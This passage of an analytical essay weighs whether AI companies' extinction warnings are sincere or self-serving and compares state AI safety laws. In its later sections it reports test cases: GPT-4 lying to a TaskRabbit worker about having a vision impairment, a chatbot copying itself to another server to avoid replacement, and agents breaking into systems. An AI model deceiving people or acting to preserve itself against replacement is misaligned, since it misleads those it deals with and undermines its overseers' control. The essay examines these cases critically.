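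Alexander also cites the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began campaigning about the dangers in 2023, while Yann LeCun, who now runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton had to leave Google first. Hinton began warning people full-time once he no longer worked for a company that sells AI, which is the reverse of what the advertising theory predicts. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and is now more alarmed than before. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

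### Warnings from before the companies

The best evidence about company leaders concerns Dario Amodei. On October 27, 2013, he joined a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence, and the record runs to 62 pages. Amodei didn't work in technology then, OpenAI didn't exist, and he wouldn't found Anthropic for another eight years. This is close to decisive evidence against the idea that he invented the danger to sell Claude. It doesn't quite show that he gave "the exact same warnings", as Alexander says, because a debate about strategy among enthusiasts is not a public forecast that AI could take over the internet within a year.

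In July 2017 Amodei told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he worked mainly on safety, in a team of himself and Christiano that a third person was about to join. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. He worked for OpenAI by then, so the interview is weaker evidence that his fear was disinterested, but it is a useful record of what he thought companies should do. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that the laboratories form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley told the New Yorker, in a passage Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

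Amodei's call in September 2026 for companies to agree on limits is recognisably the policy he favoured in 2017. But Hedley's story also shows why one person's sincerity doesn't prove that a company is sincere. Alexander says that Amodei led a faction at OpenAI that put safety first, Brockman led one that put business first, and Brockman usually won. Anyone who judged OpenAI's announcements by Amodei's convictions would have misread the company.

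Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* quotes an early remark by Sam Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime there will be great companies". He may have been joking, but he evidently saw no conflict between fearing the technology and making money from it.

Jacob Coxon's testimony is better evidence of what executives believe today than their old statements are. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. This fits Amodei's guarded answers to Anderson Cooper. Outsiders can't check what Coxon heard, though Hubinger and Marks backed parts of his account.

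### Whether the plots would work

Alexander's claim that the plots would be foolish is easiest to defend when the alleged plot is advertising. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll that found Americans of both parties worried about AI's effect on jobs. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* observes that the founders of AI companies told people their products could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed them. A company that only wanted customers could have followed the example of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who also sells AI but has dismissed fears of an AI takeover.

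This argument is weaker than the one from dates. The public may be more worried about jobs than about extinction, in which case the warnings hurt the companies less than it seems. A message that puts off voters can also attract investors, and Anthropic's record share sale went ahead while its critics were quoting its warnings back at it. Clever people also adopt foolish strategies, so the foolishness of a strategy is evidence that the companies didn't adopt it only if they would have recognised the foolishness in time.

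### Believing it and building it anyway

Some critics accept that the fear is real. David Karpf, a scholar of political communication, wrote after Coxon's resignation that the warnings weren't just marketing hype, but that this was no reason to believe them. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, says that practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, a social and intellectual movement that has long worried about superintelligence. If so, ten sincere warnings from that community may be little more evidence than one, because the people giving them may not have formed their opinions independently. This objection works well against lists of famous defectors, but less well against the survey, where people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median answer.

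C. S. Lewis's rule about the bank balance applies to Alexander's defence as much as to the accusations. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says on its page *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that executives' schemes have no bearing on what smart machines would do.

Sincerity may even make a company more dangerous. *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, on the computer scientist Cal Newport's website, calls OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face attack negligent. It suggests commitment to futurist ideas explains much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour, though it allows an upcoming share sale may have added pressure. People also have more than one motive. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, David Krueger told Canadian legislators that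 AI developers think somebody else will build it if they don't, want to make "tons of money" and, in some cases, hope that AI will replace humanity.

Other sceptics argue that nobody who really thought a machine might kill everyone would build it. Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) explains how someone might. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that companies and employees who fear superintelligence must stop work on it whatever their rivals do. Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he wants to keep Plan C as a fallback in case governments can't agree on one. Under Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment (making AI's aims match human ones) would stay as far ahead as possible, pause together when they were about to reach superintelligence, and use their lead to make it safe. They would release it just before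 less careful competitors caught up.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, but he finds the sincerity alarming. He writes that it is natural, on learning that people believe superintelligence could soon destroy the world and are still building it at full speed, to ask whether they are "some kind of death cult". He sees little practical difference between Plan C and cruder, jingoistic calls to win the race, since in both, people who consider themselves the good guys hurry to build a dangerous technology before the bad guys can.

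Buterin judges the plan by a principle from Alexander's own older essays, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C does badly on that test because most groups trust their own motives, and if they all acted on that trust, they would race. Buterin plays down the fact that Alexander puts the global pause first, and it would be careless to have no plan in case the pause fails. But Plan C also requires the leading companies to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. Alexander's evidence that they are sincere doesn't show that they would stop, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to pause.

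A shared belief in the danger doesn't predict people's policies, either. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 extinction statement. By October 2026 Altman was arguing that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman and Anthropic still differed on regulation. Elon Musk had warned about AI for a decade before his company released Grok 4 without a safety report.

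Amodei's proposals are milder than his fears. He wrote in September that models might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. Legum called his remedies "relatively toothless", although they included giving outside evaluators the same continuous access to models that employees have. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* says Amodei is more candid than most executives, but finds it disingenuous of him to compare AI to cars and aeroplanes when he thinks it has a 10 to 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for civilisation. This criticism assumes that he means what he says about the risk.

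Alexander's evidence therefore defeats some versions of the charge and leaves others untouched.

| Version of the charge | Effect of the evidence of sincerity |
|---|---|
| Companies invented the danger to sell AI | Defeated, because the fear is older than the companies |
| Only people who profit from the warnings make them | Defeated by the survey and by independent scientists |
| Company leaders don't believe what they say | Defeated for Amodei, but each other leader needs separate evidence |
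| A particular announcement exaggerates what a model can do | Stands, because a sincere founder may employ an excitable marketing department |
| The warnings distract from present harms or make AI look powerful | Stands, because this is a claim about effects |
| The rules a company supports would shut out its rivals | Stands, because sincere people can write or support such rules |
| A company doesn't act on its warnings | Stands, and becomes more serious if the company believes them |
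| The warnings are mistaken | Stands, because sincere people can be wrong |

Alexander is right about the cynical stories he describes, in which executives spread a fear they don't share, but he is wrong to treat this as settling the question of distraction and capture. Both can happen without a plot. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. A long argument about whether Amodei is sincere could benefit Anthropic, whichever side wins.

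### Ethics bashing

Even an accurate accusation can do damage if it leads people to reject the real thing as well as the pretence. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti describes this happening to ethics in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). Technology companies had used the language of ethics to argue for regulating themselves, and critics objected with good reason. But some critics came to think of ethics as nothing more than the boards and codes that companies had set up in its name, and dismissed moral philosophy along with them. Bietti calls this "ethics bashing".

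Bietti thinks ethics bashing rests on several misunderstandings. Ethics bashers mistake philosophy for a communications strategy that covers up bad behaviour. They treat it as an alternative to political representation and organising, as though people had to choose between them. They also dismiss it as abstract theorising about problems that need practical solutions. She answers that moral philosophy is a way of asking what people should do and doesn't commit anyone to self-regulation. A philosopher can use it to question whether a company should have an ethics board at all.

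Likewise, anyone who says that a company's safety tests are a sham needs some idea of what proper tests would look like, and working that out is a large part of safety research. A critic who dismisses the whole field as public relations gives up the means of proving the accusation. The parallel is imperfect, however, because moral philosophy is far older than the technology industry, whereas AI companies employ many safety researchers and control the models those researchers study. This makes it harder to separate genuine safety research from its commercial use.

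Gijs van Maanen of Utrecht University accepts Bietti's distinction but asks why ethics was so easy to misuse. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (2022), he partly blames academics' habit of writing lists of general principles, which companies can adopt without changing what they do. He cites a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on software engineers' behaviour, though he doubts how far that result generalises. He also thinks the people who write such lists are partly responsible for how companies use them.

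He would rather ethicists studied particular cases in depth. His model is a 1970s American commission on research with human subjects. Its members came from very different backgrounds but usually agreed about what to do in specific cases, and began to differ only when they turned to principles. Applied to safety, his argument supports commitments that specify a situation and what the company will do in it. Anthropic's promise to pause was specific enough that outsiders could tell when the company withdrew it. But a company also has the most reason to withdraw specific promises, since it can keep professing a general concern for safety without giving anything up.

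In March 2026, Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, raised a different worry in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*. He argues that critics of AI can whitewash themselves by making it a scapegoat for faults that people already had. He also condemns ethics-washing, which he compares to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. But he says chatbots that ask how you are feeling should not surprise people, who had already invented compulsory smiles. He recalls a notice taped to a railway station's cash register that told staff to smile when they gave change.

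Harcourt's point is a fair warning to anyone who enjoys making accusations, but it is little help in judging whether a given accusation is true. Some people are also much more responsible than others. Grok's users didn't decide to release it without a safety report, and the people who did would benefit if everyone shared the blame.

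## Whom the safety laws that AI companies support would favour

If Anthropic wants safety laws in order to hold back its competitors, it should support rules that cost small rivals more than they cost Anthropic, resist rules that restrict its own conduct, and seek influence over whoever enforces them. If it is sincere, it should support rules that restrict any sufficiently dangerous model, including its own, and accept enforcement by people it doesn't control.

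A sincere company and a scheming one would support some of the same laws. Both would welcome a law that made every company publish the kinds of safety documents they already publish. Both would also want limits on powerful open models, the sincere company because the models are dangerous and the scheming one because they are cheap. Support for exempting small companies counts against scheming, but it is poor evidence of sincerity, because someone who feared a model would care about what it could do rather than how much money its developer made.

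### SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047), a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) and over $100 million worth of computing power. It also applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting such a model on a large scale.

Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. It couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar disasters. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A violation that did harm or posed an imminent threat could bring a penalty of 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, and 30 per cent for a repeat.

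Most of the industry opposed the bill. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported federal regulation instead, and he replied that the company didn't criticise a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft sent long letters and that opponents concentrated on the testing and safety requirements. Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill too. Opponents also complained that the bill's threshold could shift until it covered startups, and that the bill favoured closed models over open ones.

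The complaint about the threshold was weak, at least against the version that passed, because from 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the $100 million. The complaint about open models was stronger. A developer would have had to plan for what other people might do by modifying its model, which is much harder once anyone can download it. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so a strict SB 1047 would probably have burdened it less than Meta.

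In a letter of July 2024, Anthropic offered to support an AI safety bill only if legislators replaced "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence, so that the state would punish companies for disasters instead of telling them how to prevent them. A company seeking regulatory capture should have welcomed the prescriptive rules. One forum reader, in *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, was alarmed by the company's proposal of "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes".

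Legislators granted much of the request. They dropped a planned Frontier Model Division, whose guidance Anthropic had thought too rigid, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Anthropic (2024) then wrote that the bill could "meaningfully improve" the prevention of serious risks, and listed its remaining concerns. Dario Amodei said the company had been "ambivalent" about the bill and had objected to the low threshold for exempting smaller companies, in the post that The Code reproduced. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

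None of this looks like an attempt to keep startups out, because a company trying to do that wouldn't ask for a weaker regulator and a wider exemption. But it supports the complaint from the safety side that Anthropic lobbied to weaken a safety bill. Anthropic's reasons were respectable, since nobody had settled on the best safety practices and officials might have written bad ones into law. Still, deterrence is a poor remedy for the disasters Anthropic fears most, because the state can't punish a company for a disaster that kills everyone, and a company that has done $500 billion of damage may be unable to pay.

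### A startup and a frontier company under SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which became law that September and took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic endorsed it and praised its reliance on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. An official analysis for the California State Assembly called an earlier draft's approach "light-touch" and noted that the draft set no particular standards for companies' safety plans.

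AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the final text, which keeps the threshold at 10²⁶ operations but applies most of the heavier duties only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. If a startup with revenue of $20 million and a frontier company with revenue of $50 billion each trained a model above the threshold, those duties would apply only to the frontier company.

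| Duty under SB 53 | Startup | Frontier company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
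| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Usually every three months |
| State fines for breaking the publication and reporting rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Most startups never train a model this large, so they have none of these duties. A startup that adapts someone else's open model counts only the computing power it used itself. Even the startup in the example can meet the first duty with a short document.

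If the full set of duties cost $4 million a year, the frontier company would pay 0.008 per cent of its revenue. The startup would take on those duties only in the year after its revenue passed $500 million, when $4 million would be at most 0.8 per cent of that revenue. That is up to a hundred times the frontier company's share, so accelerationists are right that fixed costs weigh more on smaller firms. But 0.8 per cent of revenue is hardly enough to ruin a firm. Lawfare notes that startups dispute Amodei's claims about how well the law protects them. They might, for example, pay indirectly if the companies whose models they rent raise prices.

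The frontier company doesn't suffer much either. It earns enough to cover the maximum fine in less than 11 minutes. It can also remove a promise from its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The exemption makes the law less protective, because the more a law spares small competitors, the more it relies on their being harmless. The startup has a frontier model but need not explain how it would stop the model from helping someone make a pathogen. California's legislators saw this problem and wrote in the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

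Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53, because the law mostly requires what the major developers had already begun to do. The law might even help Anthropic by stopping a large competitor from releasing a model with no safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4. But if the law protected Anthropic from startups, it would have protected the other large companies too, and Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to the San Francisco Public Press. If safety laws of this kind favoured the largest companies, more of them should have supported it.

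The same newspaper reported that late amendments to SB 53 cut the fines, narrowed protection for whistleblowers, relaxed the reporting rules and removed outside audits. Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, but the amount doesn't show whether it asked for stronger or weaker provisions. Wiener's office didn't answer a request for his correspondence with the industry, and the legislature declined to release it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies what companies tell agencies in public comments, but the letters that would settle this question are secret. The charge that Anthropic weakened SB 53 is therefore unproven, whereas its own letter proves that it weakened SB 1047.

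### New York copies California

New York's legislators passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that they rewrite it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) compares the versions, and the San Francisco Public Press traces how the reporting rules changed.

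| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | After the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones | Covered | Not covered |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Forbidden | Allowed, but the developer must report its assessment of the risk |
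| Theft of a model's weights | Developer must report it | Developer must report it if someone is killed or injured |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both versions exempt universities doing academic research. The final version also makes large developers pay for the office that oversees them and lets the state's financial regulator write further rules, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

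The San Francisco Public Press slightly overstated the problem when it concluded that companies would usually have to report an incident only after it had done harm. California's definition, on which New York modelled its own, also includes a model that deceives its developer outside a test and so materially increases the risk of catastrophe. But stolen weights are a good example of what New York lost. A thief may need months to strip out a model's safeguards, and the state could use those months if it knew about the theft.

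Almost every change in the table helps the largest companies, and none adds a burden on startups. The switch from training cost to revenue helps a different group: companies that have raised enough money to build a frontier model but haven't yet sold much. Venture capitalists invest in such companies, and Lapowsky pointed out in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the original bill would have covered them.

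Investors had pushed for a result like this. Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (Axios, 2025) reports that lobbyists asked for wording closer to SB 53 because companies wanted uniform state laws, while the sponsors won back some stronger reporting rules. State senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists.

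It is harder to show that the pressure worked. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions, and Alex Bores, the bill's other sponsor, had held a fundraiser that brought her campaign about $250,000. Her first proposal also went further than New York's own technology lobby had asked. Lapowsky's sources said that the lobby had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. Hochul said she wanted changes because the original bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough. Legislators had received 79 letters about the bill, 73 of them in favour, so there was also support for signing it unchanged.

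IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support after Hochul signed the bill. California already imposed most of the same duties on them by then, so their support is weak evidence of anything, though it does not support Sacks's claim. The final law dropped the provision on imitation models, which would have burdened some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

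### The federal ban and the election money

A federal law that stopped states from regulating AI would have removed all of these duties. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Amodei publicly opposed and the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Dayen wrote in The American Prospect that a later attempt to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill also failed, and that President Trump then promised an executive order against state AI laws. In August 2026 Amodei recalled that six months earlier most of the industry had still been pushing to override state regulation with no federal approach to replace it.

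Wanting one national law is reasonable, and Anthropic wants one too. It endorsed SB 53 because it thought AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on a federal law. A company that opposes a state law on these grounds can show it is sincere by proposing a federal one. OpenAI did so in a June 2026 blueprint, but that was 21 months after its letter against SB 1047. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, covers the blueprint. A ban on state laws with no federal law to replace them would have left companies with fewer rules.

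The companies and their investors have also paid for election campaigns. By early 2026, Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI laws, had received more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Meta had $65 million of its own for the same purpose. Leading the Future attacked Bores over the RAISE Act when he ran for Congress. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

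Some of the people who accuse Anthropic of trying to buy the rules have donated more than Anthropic has. Brockman's donations also complicate OpenAI's position, because the fund he supports attacked the law that OpenAI welcomed.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The proposals Amodei has made since September 2026 are much stricter than anything Anthropic supported in California, and they are the strongest support for Sacks's case. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

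He followed this in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that government agencies or testers they license would examine every frontier model, and that the government could block a model's release as well as its use or further training inside the company. A "speed limit" would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

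In 2024 Anthropic asked California not to enforce safety measures before any harm occurred. Amodei attributes the company's change of stance to changes in AI. He writes that slowing down in 2023 to study the models of the time would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria, whereas AI now speeds up its own development and OpenAI's agents have attacked another company. A cynic would point out that Anthropic's competitive position has also changed. In 2024 it was trailing OpenAI, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that it was winning the race by the time it asked everyone to slow down. Both changes happened at the same time, so the timing fits either explanation.

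We could learn more from the design of the speed limit. Suppose that Anthropic's best model is six months ahead of a competitor's. If the law halves everyone's rate of progress, the competitor needs a year to reach Anthropic's current level, and Anthropic keeps its lead. If the law slows only the most capable models, the competitor can catch up. Amodei said in August that he preferred to slow "the very best models while not constraining those who are catching up", which would hurt Anthropic. But in September he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and in his November outline he referred to the rate of progress "across the industry".

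He may only have meant that no company would lose by slowing down alone. But a law that lets rivals catch up would reduce some of the leader's advantage, while the theory of capture predicts a law that preserves it. Nobody can tell which kind of law he is asking for until he or a legislator writes the thresholds into a bill.

Antitrust regulators are supposed to stop leading companies from agreeing to limit what they make, and Lawfare published an argument that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety. Companies would therefore need the government's permission for a joint slowdown, whether they were sincere or acting as a cartel. The public is better protected if officials set the pace than if they let the companies set it.

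Amodei's policy towards China fits Sacks's accusation best. He wants stricter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. These measures would do Anthropic little harm and would hurt the Chinese developers who sell similar models for much less. Legum quotes the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who said on television that American companies were in "panic mode" about such competitors and wanted the government to ban open models in the name of safety. The Washington Examiner piece compares Amodei's plans to a drug company designing an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs.

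In a statement Willison quotes, Anthropic says that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". That answers McNamee's claim about a ban, but not the complaint about distillation. The crackdown on distillation also has a safety argument, because a distilled copy may acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. A company might ask for the crackdown because it fears the risks or because it wants to protect its profits, and Anthropic could have both motives.

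The evidence on enforcement is mixed. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member board with one seat for the AI industry, and barred anyone with a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Amodei's November outline gives the government the power to block models, under a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. But he has also supported a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body like FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms and is funded by them. Such a body could hire experts that a government agency can't afford, but the companies it supervised would pay its staff. Under any of these plans, it matters who chooses the evaluators and who can dismiss them.

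### Capture through weak rules

Accelerationists usually describe capture as a large company obtaining strict rules. Specialists in AI policy have worried more about lax ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about how the industry influences American AI regulation. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting came up as a way for companies to gain influence in 15 of the interviews, and advocacy in 13. The interviews are evidence of what experts suspect, but they don't measure how often capture happens, and Wei and his colleagues finished the study before California or New York had passed its law.

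Newer work suggests why the suspicion is reasonable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and legislators who know they lack expertise seek advice from the companies that have the most. Capture can produce rules that are too strict for newcomers or too lenient for everyone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory barriers to competition in recent decades. It adds that many other groups, including lawyers, teachers and doctors, might try to influence an AI regulator to protect their own jobs.

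The American bills mostly support the experts' view. Companies and investors asked for narrower duties, lower penalties or no law at all, and in California and New York they got much of what they wanted. That doesn't prove bad faith, because a company can sincerely think a bill is badly written. Critics who want evidence before they call support for a strict rule self-serving should also want it before they call support for a lenient one self-serving. But whatever the companies' motives, the effect on the public is the same. Neither state requires an outside audit or forbids a company to release a model it has found to be unreasonably dangerous.

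The accusation that Anthropic uses safety laws to crush startups therefore fails for SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It is unresolved for the speed limit and has real merit for distillation. The MisAnthropic Statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for weaker safety laws, which is true of SB 1047 but unproven for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. OpenAI, Google and Meta have a worse record on SB 1047, since they opposed the bill while Anthropic came to support it cautiously. Andreessen Horowitz has the clearest record, since it paid for campaigns against state AI laws while its co-founder warned that large companies would capture those laws.

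## How warnings dismissed as hype turned out

Some warnings that critics called hype are now old enough to compare with what happened next. This can show whether a company was right, but not whether it was sincere.

### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue almost any passage a user gave it, though it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords). It released a much smaller version and withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model.

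The announcement was more tentative than its reputation. OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss the decision again in six months. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the post, later helped found Anthropic.

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, the press ran stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", as The Gradient's *OpenAI* complained. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern discussed the accusation that the company was seeking hype, and admitted that the model's story about English-speaking unicorns had shocked him. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to "hinting about dangers without backing them up". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for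 AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also chosen a gradual release for a similar model.

OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the gaps gave researchers time to study each version's risks before the next one came out. One worrying finding was that 72 per cent of readers in a survey judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the best GPT-2 samples. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced the model, so withholding it could protect the public only for a while.

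In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but nobody had caught them doing it. Readers also found the full model's text hardly more credible than that of the version already available, rating it 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 can't explain the lack of known misuse after November 2019, when anyone could download the model. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper introducing its successor, GPT-3, still reported no successful misuse. OpenAI's researchers had monitored forums where fraudsters and malware distributors talk, and found that discussion of misuse rose and fell with media coverage of language models, so publicity about the danger may have given some people the idea. The professional analysts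 OpenAI consulted had also seen no change in the operations of state-backed hackers, who don't plan in public forums.

As far as anyone could tell, the fear was therefore mistaken about GPT-2, though OpenAI said that more reliable models might justify it. The fear was probably sincere, because OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, and a company that only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to publish evidence that its fears had not come true. OpenAI did benefit from the attention, and it ended both its first and last announcements by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

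### The CAPTCHA story

The critics have a better case against the story in GPT-4's system card. OpenAI described how the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated the story on television and in the New York Times as evidence that AI could already manipulate people.

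Quanta Magazine compared the story of GPT-4 hiring a human to solve a CAPTCHA with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to do this and which website to use. They gave it a credit card and a false name, Mary Brown, and dealt with the worker on its behalf. When it lost track of the task, they reminded it that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs but the worker could. The story was misleading, but Quanta also had to correct its own description of how the humans intervened.

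Without those details, readers would think that GPT-4 had devised the plan and carried it out alone. It came up with only the lie, and even that was less spontaneous than it seems, because the researchers had already given it a human identity to keep up. Quanta explains the lie as a statistically likely continuation, since the internet is full of complaints about CAPTCHAs from people with poor sight. That may be how the model arrived at it, but the worker was still deceived. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is sceptical of such stories, told the magazine that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

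Quanta found a similar omission in Geoffrey Hinton's story about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. The testers had told it to pursue its goal "at all cost" and had given it an email explaining how to make the copy.

There is now better evidence that AI agents can cause trouble. The reporter Alexander Martin noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. But these more alarming incidents don't make a misleading account of a 2023 experiment accurate.

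OpenAI's motive is unknown. Quanta suggests it was "perhaps" advertising, but an employee summarizing a long experiment in one paragraph might have cut the same details just to save space.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos, and what critics doubted

Anthropic made a much larger claim in April 2026, when it said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the company was withholding the model until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits (ways of using a flaw to attack a system) and combine those into complete attacks.

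Some critics mostly discussed motive, including Sam Altman, who called the warning fear-based marketing, and others in the BBC's article on why AI companies want to frighten people. Others examined the evidence. Flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* found that the model's 244-page system card had no count or list of the flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate (how often the model reported a flaw that wasn't real). The claim of "thousands" of flaws appeared only in Anthropic's blog posts.

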